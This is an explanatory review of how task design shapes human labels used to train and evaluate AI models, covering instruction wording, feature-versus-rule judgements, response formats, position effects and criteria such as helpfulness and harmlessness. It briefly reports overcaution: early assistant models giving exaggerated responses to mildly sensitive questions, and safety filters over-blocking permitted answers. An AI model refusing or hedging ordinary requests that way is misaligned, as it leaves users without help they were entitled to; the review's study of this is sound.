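The first four versions express much the same idea, and their results show no clear pattern. When workers judged word by word, they marked a smaller share of words under "critical" than under "support" in film reviews, but a larger share in common-sense questions, even though "critical" might seem the stricter standard. With 100 texts of each kind and three workers per text, many of these differences may be due to chance.

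The removal instruction had a more consistent effect. It produced the fewest marked words in both sets of texts, and only 10% of those words were common ones such as "the" or "is", compared with 16% to 28% for the other versions. Workers given this instruction also agreed most on film reviews, though not on common-sense questions. They could imagine the text without the word, whereas workers given the vague versions had to decide what "important" meant.

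Examples that marked whole phrases increased the share of words workers marked by 13 percentage points in film reviews and 8 in common-sense questions, compared with the same instruction without examples. Examples that marked only the essential words did not reduce the share. Neither kind of example made workers agree more.

Researchers use these marks to judge explanation methods, techniques that estimate which words led a model to its decision. For film reviews, Chiang and Lee used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely five such methods agreed with the workers' marks. Integrated Gradients came first against marks made under the removal instruction, scoring 0.47, while two related methods scored 0.42 each. Against marks from workers who had seen whole-phrase examples, it scored 0.34 and the other two scored 0.41. Changing the instructions could therefore change which method a researcher judges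 best, although Chiang and Lee don't report whether these gaps are larger than chance would produce.

### Is the feature present, or does it break the rule?

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two questions that should logically have the same answer. They invented four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule listed three features, any one of which broke it. For example, an outfit broke the dress code if it showed a lot of skin, displayed text or images, or included short shorts or a short skirt.

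For each rule, the researchers selected 2,000 pictures or comments. One group of workers on Mechanical Turk said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing about any rule. The researchers counted a yes to any feature as a judgment that the item broke the rule. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty workers from each group judged each item.

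Workers found fewer violations when the researchers asked about the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Tests on individual items found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals, and for about 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the first group disagreed with the rest. For comments, the figure was 3.5% overall. Each test had up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so chance alone could explain the differences on individual comments, though the small average gap for comments was still significant. Of the four sets, comments most resemble chatbot outputs, so the large effects for meals and dogs may not carry over to judgements of text.

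The way the researchers combined the answers could explain some of the gap, because three questions give a worker three chances to say yes by mistake. If each question has a 5% chance of a mistaken yes, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But workers who judged the rule also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which combining the answers doesn't explain. They might have left features unmarked to be consistent with a "no" they had already given, but the researchers found no significant difference when they asked about the features first on a subsample of items.

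Workers in the first group may have lacked context, so a third group answered the feature questions after reading what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still differed significantly from those of workers who judged the rule. For meals and dogs, the added context did not significantly change the feature answers.

In another check, similar to the survey question about forbidding and allowing, the researchers asked on a subsample whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it. They again found no significant difference. Using only a subsample, they could have missed a small effect, but the choice between "comply" and "violate" apparently mattered less than whether workers were applying a rule.

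The researchers did not strictly randomize workers. They released the versions one after another and blocked workers from doing more than one version with the same set of items. Judging rules also took longer and paid slightly more. Different people may therefore have chosen different versions, or workers may have thought harder about rules. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and gender, but this rules out only the most obvious differences between the groups.

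Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each of the two kinds of labels and tested them on new items, counting the direct judgements about rules as correct. In all four settings, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often than those trained on direct judgements. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% label noise, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

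The choice of test labels favoured models trained on judgements about rules. This is fair if the model will be used to make such judgements. For a model that finds pictures of short skirts in a catalogue, the feature labels would be the natural standard.

### One question asked in two ways, or two questions?

Balagopalan and colleagues call their result surprising because the rules were explicit. If an outfit with a short skirt breaks the dress code, anyone who sees a short skirt should also see a violation. On this view, workers in both versions answer the same question, and the gap between their answers is a framing effect, like the effect of describing the same outcome in terms of "survival" or "mortality".

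But the two versions are equivalent only if "short" means the same in both, and the word has no fixed boundary. Workers who describe a picture can call a borderline skirt short without consequences. When the same answer means that someone has broken a rule, a mistake could harm that person. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that this led workers to decide borderline cases in the person's favor. In MIT IMES's *Study*, a news release about the paper, senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that people would label features differently "if they knew those features would be used for a judgment".

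A worker can reasonably require more evidence to accuse someone of breaking a dress code than to describe their clothes, so the same worker could defend giving different answers to the two versions. The two versions therefore look more like separate questions than one question worded two ways. This argument is weaker for meals and dogs, where the gap was largest, because the label doesn't accuse anyone in the picture. A worker might still worry about a family losing its pet, but it is harder to see who is harmed when a school rejects a meal. Perhaps people become more cautious whenever they apply a rule.

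The experiment can't settle this because no worker answered both versions for the same items. Researchers could have workers answer both, then show them any conflicting answers and ask whether they want to change either. Workers who had reacted to the phrasing would presumably change one answer, while those who had understood the versions as different questions would keep both. In either case, guidelines that define "short" as a number of centimetres above the knee would probably narrow the gap.

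Developers face the same choice when they have workers label a chatbot's answers for safety. They can ask "Does this answer contain medical advice?" or "Does this answer break the rule against medical advice?" If workers answer as they did for meals and dogs, the first question will produce more yeses, and a filter trained on those labels will block answers that the same workers would have allowed if asked the second.

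## Response format: scores, pairwise choices, and choosing the best or the worst

Workers can record their judgements only in the form the task allows. A worker who rates two answers 5 out of 7 each, for example, records no preference between them, even if one seemed slightly better. Researchers and developers mainly use five formats.

| Format | What the worker records | Can the worker record a tie? |
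|---|---|---|
| Score | A number for each output, such as 1 to 7 | Yes, by giving two outputs the same number |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two outputs is better | Only if the task has a button for it |
| Strength-of-preference scale | Which of two outputs is better, and by how much | Only if the scale has a middle point |
| Ranking | The order of several outputs | Only if outputs can share a rank |
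| Best-and-worst selection | The best and the worst of a small set | Not in the usual version |

Developers usually train on relative judgements and keep scores as extra information, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert describes the strength-of-preference scale as the most common format. Some early projects used eight-point scales, which have no midpoint for a tie.

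Best-and-worst selection is less familiar. Suppose a worker sees outputs A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst. This settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual way to turn such picks into a score:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

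If a text appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in five and worst in one, it scores 0.5. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 sets of four sentences to measure how strongly each sentence praised someone.

### Ties and "cannot tell"

Some designers leave out the tie option on purpose. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had workers compare two answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. They left out ties so that workers would look harder at small differences. Workers could decline to choose only if neither answer was valid. Uncertainty then showed up as disagreement between workers instead of in individual labels. In 22% of tasks, the workers disagreed in ways that averaged out to about zero, and the researchers left these tasks out of the training data.

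Tie buttons also differ in what they record. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used one button for answers that were equally good or equally bad. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares synthetic speech, had separate buttons for "Both Good" and "Both Bad". Separate buttons let developers identify ties between bad outputs, which they would not want a model to imitate.

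None of these buttons lets workers record that they can't judge. A worker who doesn't understand the difference between two answers about tax law may click "tie" or guess. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers, so some recorded ties and slight preferences are probably guesses.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

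It would be natural to expect the same order from every format, since someone who prefers A to B should choose A and also put a higher value on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often do not. Their experiments used pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. On average it pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
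- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average it pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Across the six pairs reported, students chose the safer bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal. When students had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet.

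Careless answers would have produced more reversals in the other direction. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preference for the safer bet about as strong when they later reversed it as when they did not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing. The $4 prize needs almost no adjustment, but the $16 prize needs a large one, and people adjust too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare chances with chances and prizes with prizes. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. People priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger, but the size of the prize had no relation to their choices. Larger possible losses affected choices but not prices.

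The students in these two experiments only imagined the bets, but reversals also appeared when 14 people played for real money. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic later published in part, one participant was offered a near-certain 400 points or a long shot at 1,600, and all three times he chose the safer bet. But he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550 points, and the safer bet at 400 each time. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet that he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the cycle could then repeat. Two of the 11 participants interviewed in that experiment refused to change any answer, even after hearing about such a scheme. The researchers also found reversals among casino patrons, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

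Ghafouri and colleagues apply this finding to preference labels, as a conflict between direct choices and ratings on numerical scales. But participants in the 1971 experiments gave prices, not ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic mention earlier evidence that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the chances of winning, as choices do. The size of a prize may influence a price especially easily because both are in dollars, whereas an answer about South African politics contains nothing that translates so directly into a score out of 7. The gambling experiments therefore make it plausible that format affects preference labels, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments on text.

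### Scores and choices for the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats on 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. On Mechanical Turk, 13 workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or marked them as equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgements per item, then checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one that workers chose. They ran the same comparison on about 42,000 pairs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

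| Scores compared with direct choices | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's figure of about 60% disagreement between formats is correct but easy to misread, because in most of these cases one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The paper describes rounding the average of three scores to a whole number, which probably added ties. Reversals, where the two formats gave different winners, were much rarer overall, but they made up about a third of the pairs that had a winner in both formats.

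Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so some of the disagreement would have appeared without any change of format. Bansal and colleagues provide a rough baseline by comparing a fourth worker's choices with the combined choices of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when one side was a tie and the other wasn't. Counted the same way, agreement between people's scores and choices is about 63%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the combined judgement of three people should be more reliable than one person's. But they suggest that ordinary disagreement between workers explains much of the mismatch between people's scores and choices.

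The GPT-3.5-Turbo result avoids this problem because the same model did both tasks, but ties weaken it. The model gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so many scores were tied. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed with the order of the answers.

Conflicts were more common when the two answers were close in quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers then attend to different qualities in each format, but they do not describe those qualities consistently. According to the abstract, people scored denser answers higher and favoured accuracy when choosing. But in the example they discuss in the paper, workers chose an answer because it was dense, and those who scored it marked it down for the same reason.

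HelpSteer2-Preference reports a very different result. Its workers scored both answers from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference. The difference between the two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Workers saw both answers together and had just scored them, so they may have wanted their choice to match. The researchers also used only the three most similar preferences for each task and dropped tasks where even these were far apart, which removed much of the disagreement. Even so, when two answers had the same score, workers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point score seems to hide many small preferences that a choice can record.

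People may also agree more when they make pairwise choices than when they give scores. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each type of painting. On Kendall's W, where 1 means that all the experts ranked the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. There was more data for choices, since each expert scored 50 paintings on each quality but made 612 comparisons, but the researchers report that the gap remained when they equalized the number of judgements. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and experts judging paintings may differ from crowd workers reading text.

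Scores contain information that choices lack, since someone who prefers answer A to answer B may think both are terrible. Zhao and colleagues therefore used choices to rank the paintings and scores to place that ranking on a scale from 1 to 5. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose a different combination, in which evaluators first give items a thumbs up or down and then compare the promising ones with each other. They tested this in simulations, so the results may not hold if real evaluators behave differently from the simulated ones.

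### Which trained model looks better

Bansal and colleagues also trained two reward models, one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and one on its choices. For each of 553 new requests, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both formats. Ties counted as half a win.

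When people chose between answers, a randomly picked Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the model trained on choices won 45.1%. When people scored the answers separately, the gains over a random pick were 5.0 points for the score-trained model and 4.3 for the choice-trained model.

Which reward model did better thus depended on the test format, and Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. But with 553 requests, the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance, and even the 5.9-point gap is around the limit of what chance would produce. It is safer to conclude that the choice-trained model had an advantage in one format and no clear advantage in the other. A developer who both trains and tests with choices could overestimate how much users will notice the improvement.

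Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on either scores or pairwise choices for the same answers and found little difference. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the best model trained on scores reached 93.0%, and the best trained from scratch on choices reached 92.7%. Training on the scores first and then on the choices gave 93.7%, so the two kinds of label may be more useful together.

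### Scoring with a written rubric

*DARC* (2026) describes an evaluation in which five people scored each answer from 0 to 10. The rubric (a written standard for giving scores) and reference points for the scale were on screen throughout. The raters also used the same rubric to choose between two answers.

Goldberger and Rudi mention that a thumbs up can mean different things to different people. Rubrics could reduce this weakness of scores. If a rubric reserves scores above 8 for answers with no factual errors, a generous worker and a strict one have less room to differ. But a rubric can lead workers to overlook a fault that it doesn't list. *DARC* uses rubrics in both formats, so it can't show what the rubric contributes. A direct test would randomly assign workers to judge the same answers with or without a rubric. Such tests seem to be rare for chatbot answers, although detailed criteria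 are now part of the work on projects such as the one at Mercor.

### Are reward models less sensitive to bad answers?

Pairwise choices usually record which answer is better, so reward models may learn more about good answers than about bad ones. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) provide some relevant evidence in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each of ten public reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on its vocabulary.

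The models distinguished more finely among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. In one model, the scores of the 20 or so best answers, from "LOVE" to "miracle", covered a range of 0.70 points, while those of the 20 or so worst, which included "murderers" and several slurs, covered only 0.38. The models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but this second pattern reversed when the researchers asked a negative version of the question. Negative words are suitable answers to a negative question, so both results are consistent with models that make finer distinctions among suitable answers.

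The label format might be responsible. Workers who look for the better answer may focus on merits and think little about how bad the other answer is. This is only a hypothesis, because Christian and colleagues studied finished reward models and did not vary the raters' task. The word "greatest" and its negative counterpart appeared in the question given to the model, and raters never saw them.

There is also a logical difficulty, because with two answers and no ties, picking the better one identifies the worse one too, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two descriptions the same way. Any effect would have to come from what workers notice, which depends on the wording of the comparison question. Another possibility is that the training data contain few pairs of terrible answers, so the models never learn to tell them apart.

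With larger sets, the format limits what workers can record. If they pick only the best of four answers, the other three remain unordered. Picking the worst as well adds two comparisons. The worst may also be easier to judge in some material. In the study of historical biodiversity texts, two pairs of people agreed more about the worst text (Cohen's kappas of 0.62 and 0.65) than about the best (0.56 and 0.51). The researchers think this difference was probably peculiar to their data.

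### The order of the answers

Workers may favour an answer because it appears first or last. Researchers can test for this by showing the same pair in both orders, as Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did with both models and people in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. A worker who picks the first answer both times has chosen a different text each time. A worker choosing at random would do this for a quarter of the pairs, so a few such cases are not evidence of bias.

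Watts and colleagues ran the same check in a large evaluation in ten Indian languages, in which three people judged each pair of answers. They repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and showed each model's answers first as often as second. The models ranged from very weak to very strong, so many choices were probably too easy for position to affect them. Position could matter more when answers are close in quality, as they often are when a developer samples several from one model.

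In HelpSteer2-Preference, workers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a gap too large to be chance across roughly 9,000 tasks. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that workers may have been influenced by the answer they read last, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The second answer also received the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9%. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but it doesn't rule out a position effect, because workers saw both answers when scoring them.

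Randomizing the order of the answers, as in *DARC*, prevents position from consistently favouring one model, though position can still affect individual labels. The order of the questions may also matter. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, raters gave their overall preference first and could not change it after seeing detailed questions about six qualities of the speech. The researchers wanted a first impression, without reasons made up afterwards. Workers on HelpSteer2-Preference and OpenAI's InstructGPT answered the detailed questions first.

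## The question asked in a preference comparison

Workers in a preference comparison often learn what to judge from one short question, such as which of two outputs is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether rewording the question changes people's choices. They used paths through a simple computer game instead of chatbot answers, which let them calculate exactly which path each wording should favour.

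### Two ways to judge an unfinished journey

In the game, a player drives a van across a grid towards a destination worth 50 points. The player loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds 1 point, a roadblock takes 1 away, and running into a sheep ends the game with a loss of 50. Participants learned these rules by playing, then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. Most paths stopped before the van reached the destination, so participants could reasonably compare them in two ways.

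One way is to add up the points earned so far, which is the partial return:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where r₁ is the points from the first move, r₂ the points from the second, and so on. The other way is to ask how far the path falls short of perfect play. This shortfall is the regret:

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V(start) is the most points a player could earn from the starting position, and V(end) is the most they could still earn from where the path stops. Regret is zero if every move was the best available.

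Each measure gives a model of how people choose, using the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

The order changes in the second line because lower regret is better.

Suppose the destination is four moves away and the van loses 1 point per move. Path A uses its three moves to fetch a coin and ends five moves from the destination. Path B heads straight for the destination and ends one move away. The coin lies off every shortest route and disappears once the van has collected it. A perfect player would earn 50 − 4 = 46 points from the starting position.

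| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Most points still available | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Best possible final score | 43 | 46 |
| Regret | 46 − 43 = 3 | 46 − 46 = 0 |

Someone who judges by partial return will prefer A with a probability of logistic(1), or about 0.73. Someone who judges by regret will prefer B with a probability of logistic(3), or about 0.95. (In the experiment's own game, coins stay in place. If the van passed the same coin again on its way to the destination, A's regret would be 2.)

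A training algorithm has to assume one of these models, and it can learn something false if it assumes the wrong one. For example, a worker may choose B because it is the better route. Both paths have the same number of moves, but only the rejected one includes a coin, so for an algorithm that assumes partial return, the simplest explanation of the choice is that coins are bad.

### Three wordings of the question

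Most RLHF algorithms assume partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to know whether they could get people to choose in the way an algorithm assumes, without changing what people value. In their wording experiment, three groups had the same training and saw the same pairs of paths, but answered different questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was an attempt to focus people on partial return.
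- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was an attempt to focus them on regret.

The researchers proposed several questions and chose the last two by voting among themselves. They recruited participants on Prolific, assigned them to groups at random, and kept nine people per group, each of whom judged 50 pairs. The table shows how often people chose the path that each rule favours.

| Question | Choices that fit partial return | Choices that fit regret |
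|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| "… better immediate outcomes?" | 65.2% | Not reported |
| "… better decision-making?" | Not reported | 68.7% |

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the fit with partial return by about 10 percentage points, a statistically significant effect that the researchers describe as relatively small. Asking about decision-making made no clear difference. People asked only which path they preferred already agreed with the regret rule about 70% of the time, so the decision-making question had less room to increase agreement.

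Even the significant result is less certain than it looks. The statistical tests appear to treat more than 400 choices per group as independent, although only nine people made them. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.05 between choices by the same person would be enough to make the 10-point gap no longer significant at the usual threshold.

The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants for doing badly on a test of the rules or preferring a path that ended at a sheep. The exclusion rates were similar across groups, between 50% and 59%, but removing so many people after random assignment can still make the groups differ. The results describe people who understood the game and paid attention. Less careful workers might not notice a change in the question.

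### When luck separates a good choice from a good result

In the first game, every move had a predictable result, so a path with low regret always left the van in a good position. When results depend on luck, choices with the same regret can have different outcomes. For example, if a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1% chance of paying $100, buying it loses $1 on average. The regret is therefore $1 whether the buyer ends up gaining $98 or losing $2.

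A third measure, the change in expected return, captures this difference in results:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

where the V terms now stand for the average score under perfect play. Regret has to compare each move with the best alternative before anyone knows how it will turn out:

regret = sum over all moves of [V(position) − Q(position, move)]

Here Q is the average score from making that move and playing perfectly afterwards.

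Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced luck by adding tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good choice far from the destination and a poor one close to it. Three new groups of ten people answered the neutral question, the question about decision-making, or a new one: "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped the new question would make people consider both the points earned and the van's final position, since both affect the change in expected return.

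Neither rewording had a significant effect in the intended direction. One raised the share of choices that fitted the change in expected return only slightly, from 67.8% to 69.4%. The other, which asked about decision-making, was meant to raise the share that fitted regret, but that share was 61.2%, compared with 65.9% under the neutral question.

But the "start with" question did make the choices fit the regret model significantly better, as measured by their probability under the model. The paper reports p < 0.05 for this unintended effect in its main text and p < 0.01 in an appendix. The researchers ran several tests, so one surprising result could be chance. The effect could also come from a second meaning of the question, because "prefer to start with" may suggest choosing a path before knowing where it leads, which is close to judging by regret. A designer who wants a question to have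 a particular effect would have to test it on people first.

### Training people and showing them the scores

The researchers also tried more forceful methods. In one experiment, they taught people to calculate partial return or regret, worked through an example, and gave feedback on practice choices. In a second, people had the same training but then judged paths in a spaceship game with different points. In a third, the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen. The table compares the share of choices that fitted each rule with the share in that experiment's control group.

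| Method | Partial return: control and influenced | Regret: control and influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| Scores shown on screen | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |

Training in the same game had significant effects for both rules, but the trained groups also answered more explicit questions, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group said which path it preferred. Asking about the highest score so far leaves much less to interpretation than asking about "immediate outcomes". This wording may account for a good part of the difference, but no group answered the explicit questions without the training, so the two effects can't be separated.

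People also applied a rule they only partly accepted. Those trained on partial return followed it in about three-quarters of their choices, although their average agreement with it was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Average agreement with the regret rule was 6.3.

Training on partial return carried over to the new game, but training on regret did not. Regret is harder to calculate, and people trained on it reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2). The researchers suspect that learning a second game left them too tired to apply the rule.

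Showing participants the scores had large effects, even though nobody told them to use the scores. This experiment was also the largest, with around 40 people per group. Developers can't use this method to collect real training data, because they would already need to know the correct scores. But the result suggests that people readily adopt a number on the screen as their standard. The participants and paths differed between experiments, as did the platform in the last row, so comparisons are safest within each row.

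### What an algorithm learned from the choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used the choices to train reward functions, which score moves much as a reward model scores answers. They divided each group's choices into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each, and calculated how a van would drive to maximize it. They counted the driving as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is perfect driving.

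In the first wording experiment, choices made under either reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than choices made under the neutral question. The improvement is puzzling for the decision-making question, which had hardly changed how well people's choices fitted the regret rule. The researchers judged these results from graphs and did not test them for significance, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. In the game with tunnels, the "start with" question also led to better rewards when the algorithm assumed the change in expected return, but the results for the decision-making question were mixed.

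Better agreement with a model did not guarantee a better reward function. People trained on partial return followed that rule far more closely than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their choices were poor, apparently because the comparisons left out information the algorithm needed. If two paths both have three moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the difference unchanged, so an algorithm that assumes partial return can't use such pairs to tell the original points from the raised ones. But with the raised points, a move that lost 1 point now earns 1, and a van that earns points by moving scores highest by driving around forever.

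Pairs in which one path reaches the destination early can expose this mistake, because the two paths have different numbers of moves. When the researchers added 50 such artificial comparisons, the algorithm found near-optimal rewards more often for every group. A developer could therefore word a question well, get consistent answers, and still train a poor model because the workers weren't shown the right pairs.

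### From paths on a grid to answers from a chatbot

These experiments show that wording can affect preference labels, but they provide little evidence of how much it affects judgements of a language model's answers. Participants had learned exactly how many points everything was worth. People who compare two answers about South African politics have no set point values, so they must decide what matters as well as how to weigh it. That could make them more sensitive to the question's wording, or they could rely on habits that the wording does not change.

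The contrast between partial return and regret also largely disappears when both outputs are complete answers to the same prompt, because no later steps follow. It could reappear in longer tasks. Suppose one assistant asks which version of a program the user has, while another immediately starts giving instructions. Workers may prefer the second if asked about "immediate outcomes" but the first if asked about "decision-making". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful for training language models on such longer tasks.

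Randomized tests of how question wording affects people's comparisons of chatbot answers are hard to find, and there may be none from 2025 or 2026. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey on how stable people's preference labels are. Other recent experiments use language models as the judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models choosing the funnier of two jokes under four versions of the instructions, made up of two wordings of the comparison, each with and without a role such as a professional comedian. The same design would work with people, and would separate the effect of a role from the effect of the wording. *AIR* (2025) reports controlled comparisons of annotation methods, again with models giving the scores.

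Developers may have run such tests without publishing them. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who also treat RLHF as a kind of survey, read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They conclude that current disclosure about RLHF is not enough to evaluate deployed systems from the standpoint of people with different values.

### What "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" ask for

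Questions about chatbot answers often name a criterion, and "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" are especially common. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes what researchers usually mean by these words. A helpful model completes tasks, asks follow-up questions when necessary and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest model gives accurate information and expresses appropriate uncertainty. A harmless model avoids offensive behaviour, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive subjects.

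Workers don't always see definitions like these. OpenAI explained its criteria at length for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. In 2022, Anthropic instead largely let workers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). It hoped that varied data from many people would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset it had checked more intensively.

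Written definitions can also differ between projects, so a label of "more helpful" from one may mean something quite different in another. The guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) set a scale of 0 to 3 for helpfulness and exclude safety from the judgement. Suppose a user asks how to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and the model refuses and briefly warns of the danger. Someone who thinks a helpful model should redirect ill-informed requests could rate this reply highly, but under these guidelines a reply without depth or detail scores 0, even if it raises a safety concern.

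Asking about each criterion separately makes the labels easier to interpret, but the developer then has to decide how to combine them. Anthropic kept separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many of the project's early models gave exaggerated responses to even remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed too much emphasis on harmlessness and partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during training.

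### How much the question leaves to the worker

Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom to decide what counts as better. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One answer may be the most accurate, another may do more to encourage the user to see a doctor, and a third may be the most reassuring. If workers are asked only which answer is better, they have to decide which of these qualities matters most, and the label doesn't record their reason.

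To measure this freedom, they took pairs of answers from two datasets with human preference labels, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each pair under 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, one principle at a time. GPT-4o could also say that a principle favoured neither answer. The principles conflicted for only 15–20% of pairs. For the rest, either every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

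The human labels often contradicted the principles even when the principles did not conflict with each other. In HH-RLHF, this happened for 28.9% of such pairs. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which is probably too strong. A single principle was enough for a "consensus" if the other 20 favored neither answer, and a worker may have had a good reason that was not on the list. GPT-4o could also have misjudged the answers. When GPT-4o chose between the answers itself, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that it agreed with its own earlier judgments. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted the consensus for 15.6% and 9.3% of pairs in HH-RLHF, respectively.

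When principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often the human label matched each one. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of outputs, to give each principle a weight.

Rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty carried the most weight in the HH-RLHF harmlessness labels, and being helpful carried little, as one would hope for in data about harm. But no principle determined the preferred response every time it conflicted with another.

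PKU-SafeRLHF is especially relevant to question wording because its answer pairs have three kinds of human label: which answer is better in general, which is more helpful and which is safer. For each label, the last column of the table gives the percentage of principle pairs that are in the opposite order from their order under the general label. Identical rankings would score 0% and unrelated ones about 50%.

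| Label | Contradicts a consensus of principles | Ranking differs from the general label |
|---|---|---|
| Better in general | 14.4% | 0% |
| More helpful | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Safer | 14.0% | 32.1% |

The general label does not closely match either specific criterion. Buyl and colleagues infer that people who gave it cared more about helpfulness than about safety, because its ranking is closer to the helpfulness label's. This inference is tentative because the gap between 25.6% and 32.1% is only about as large as its statistical uncertainty. The paper also has no baseline for how much two sets of general labels would differ.

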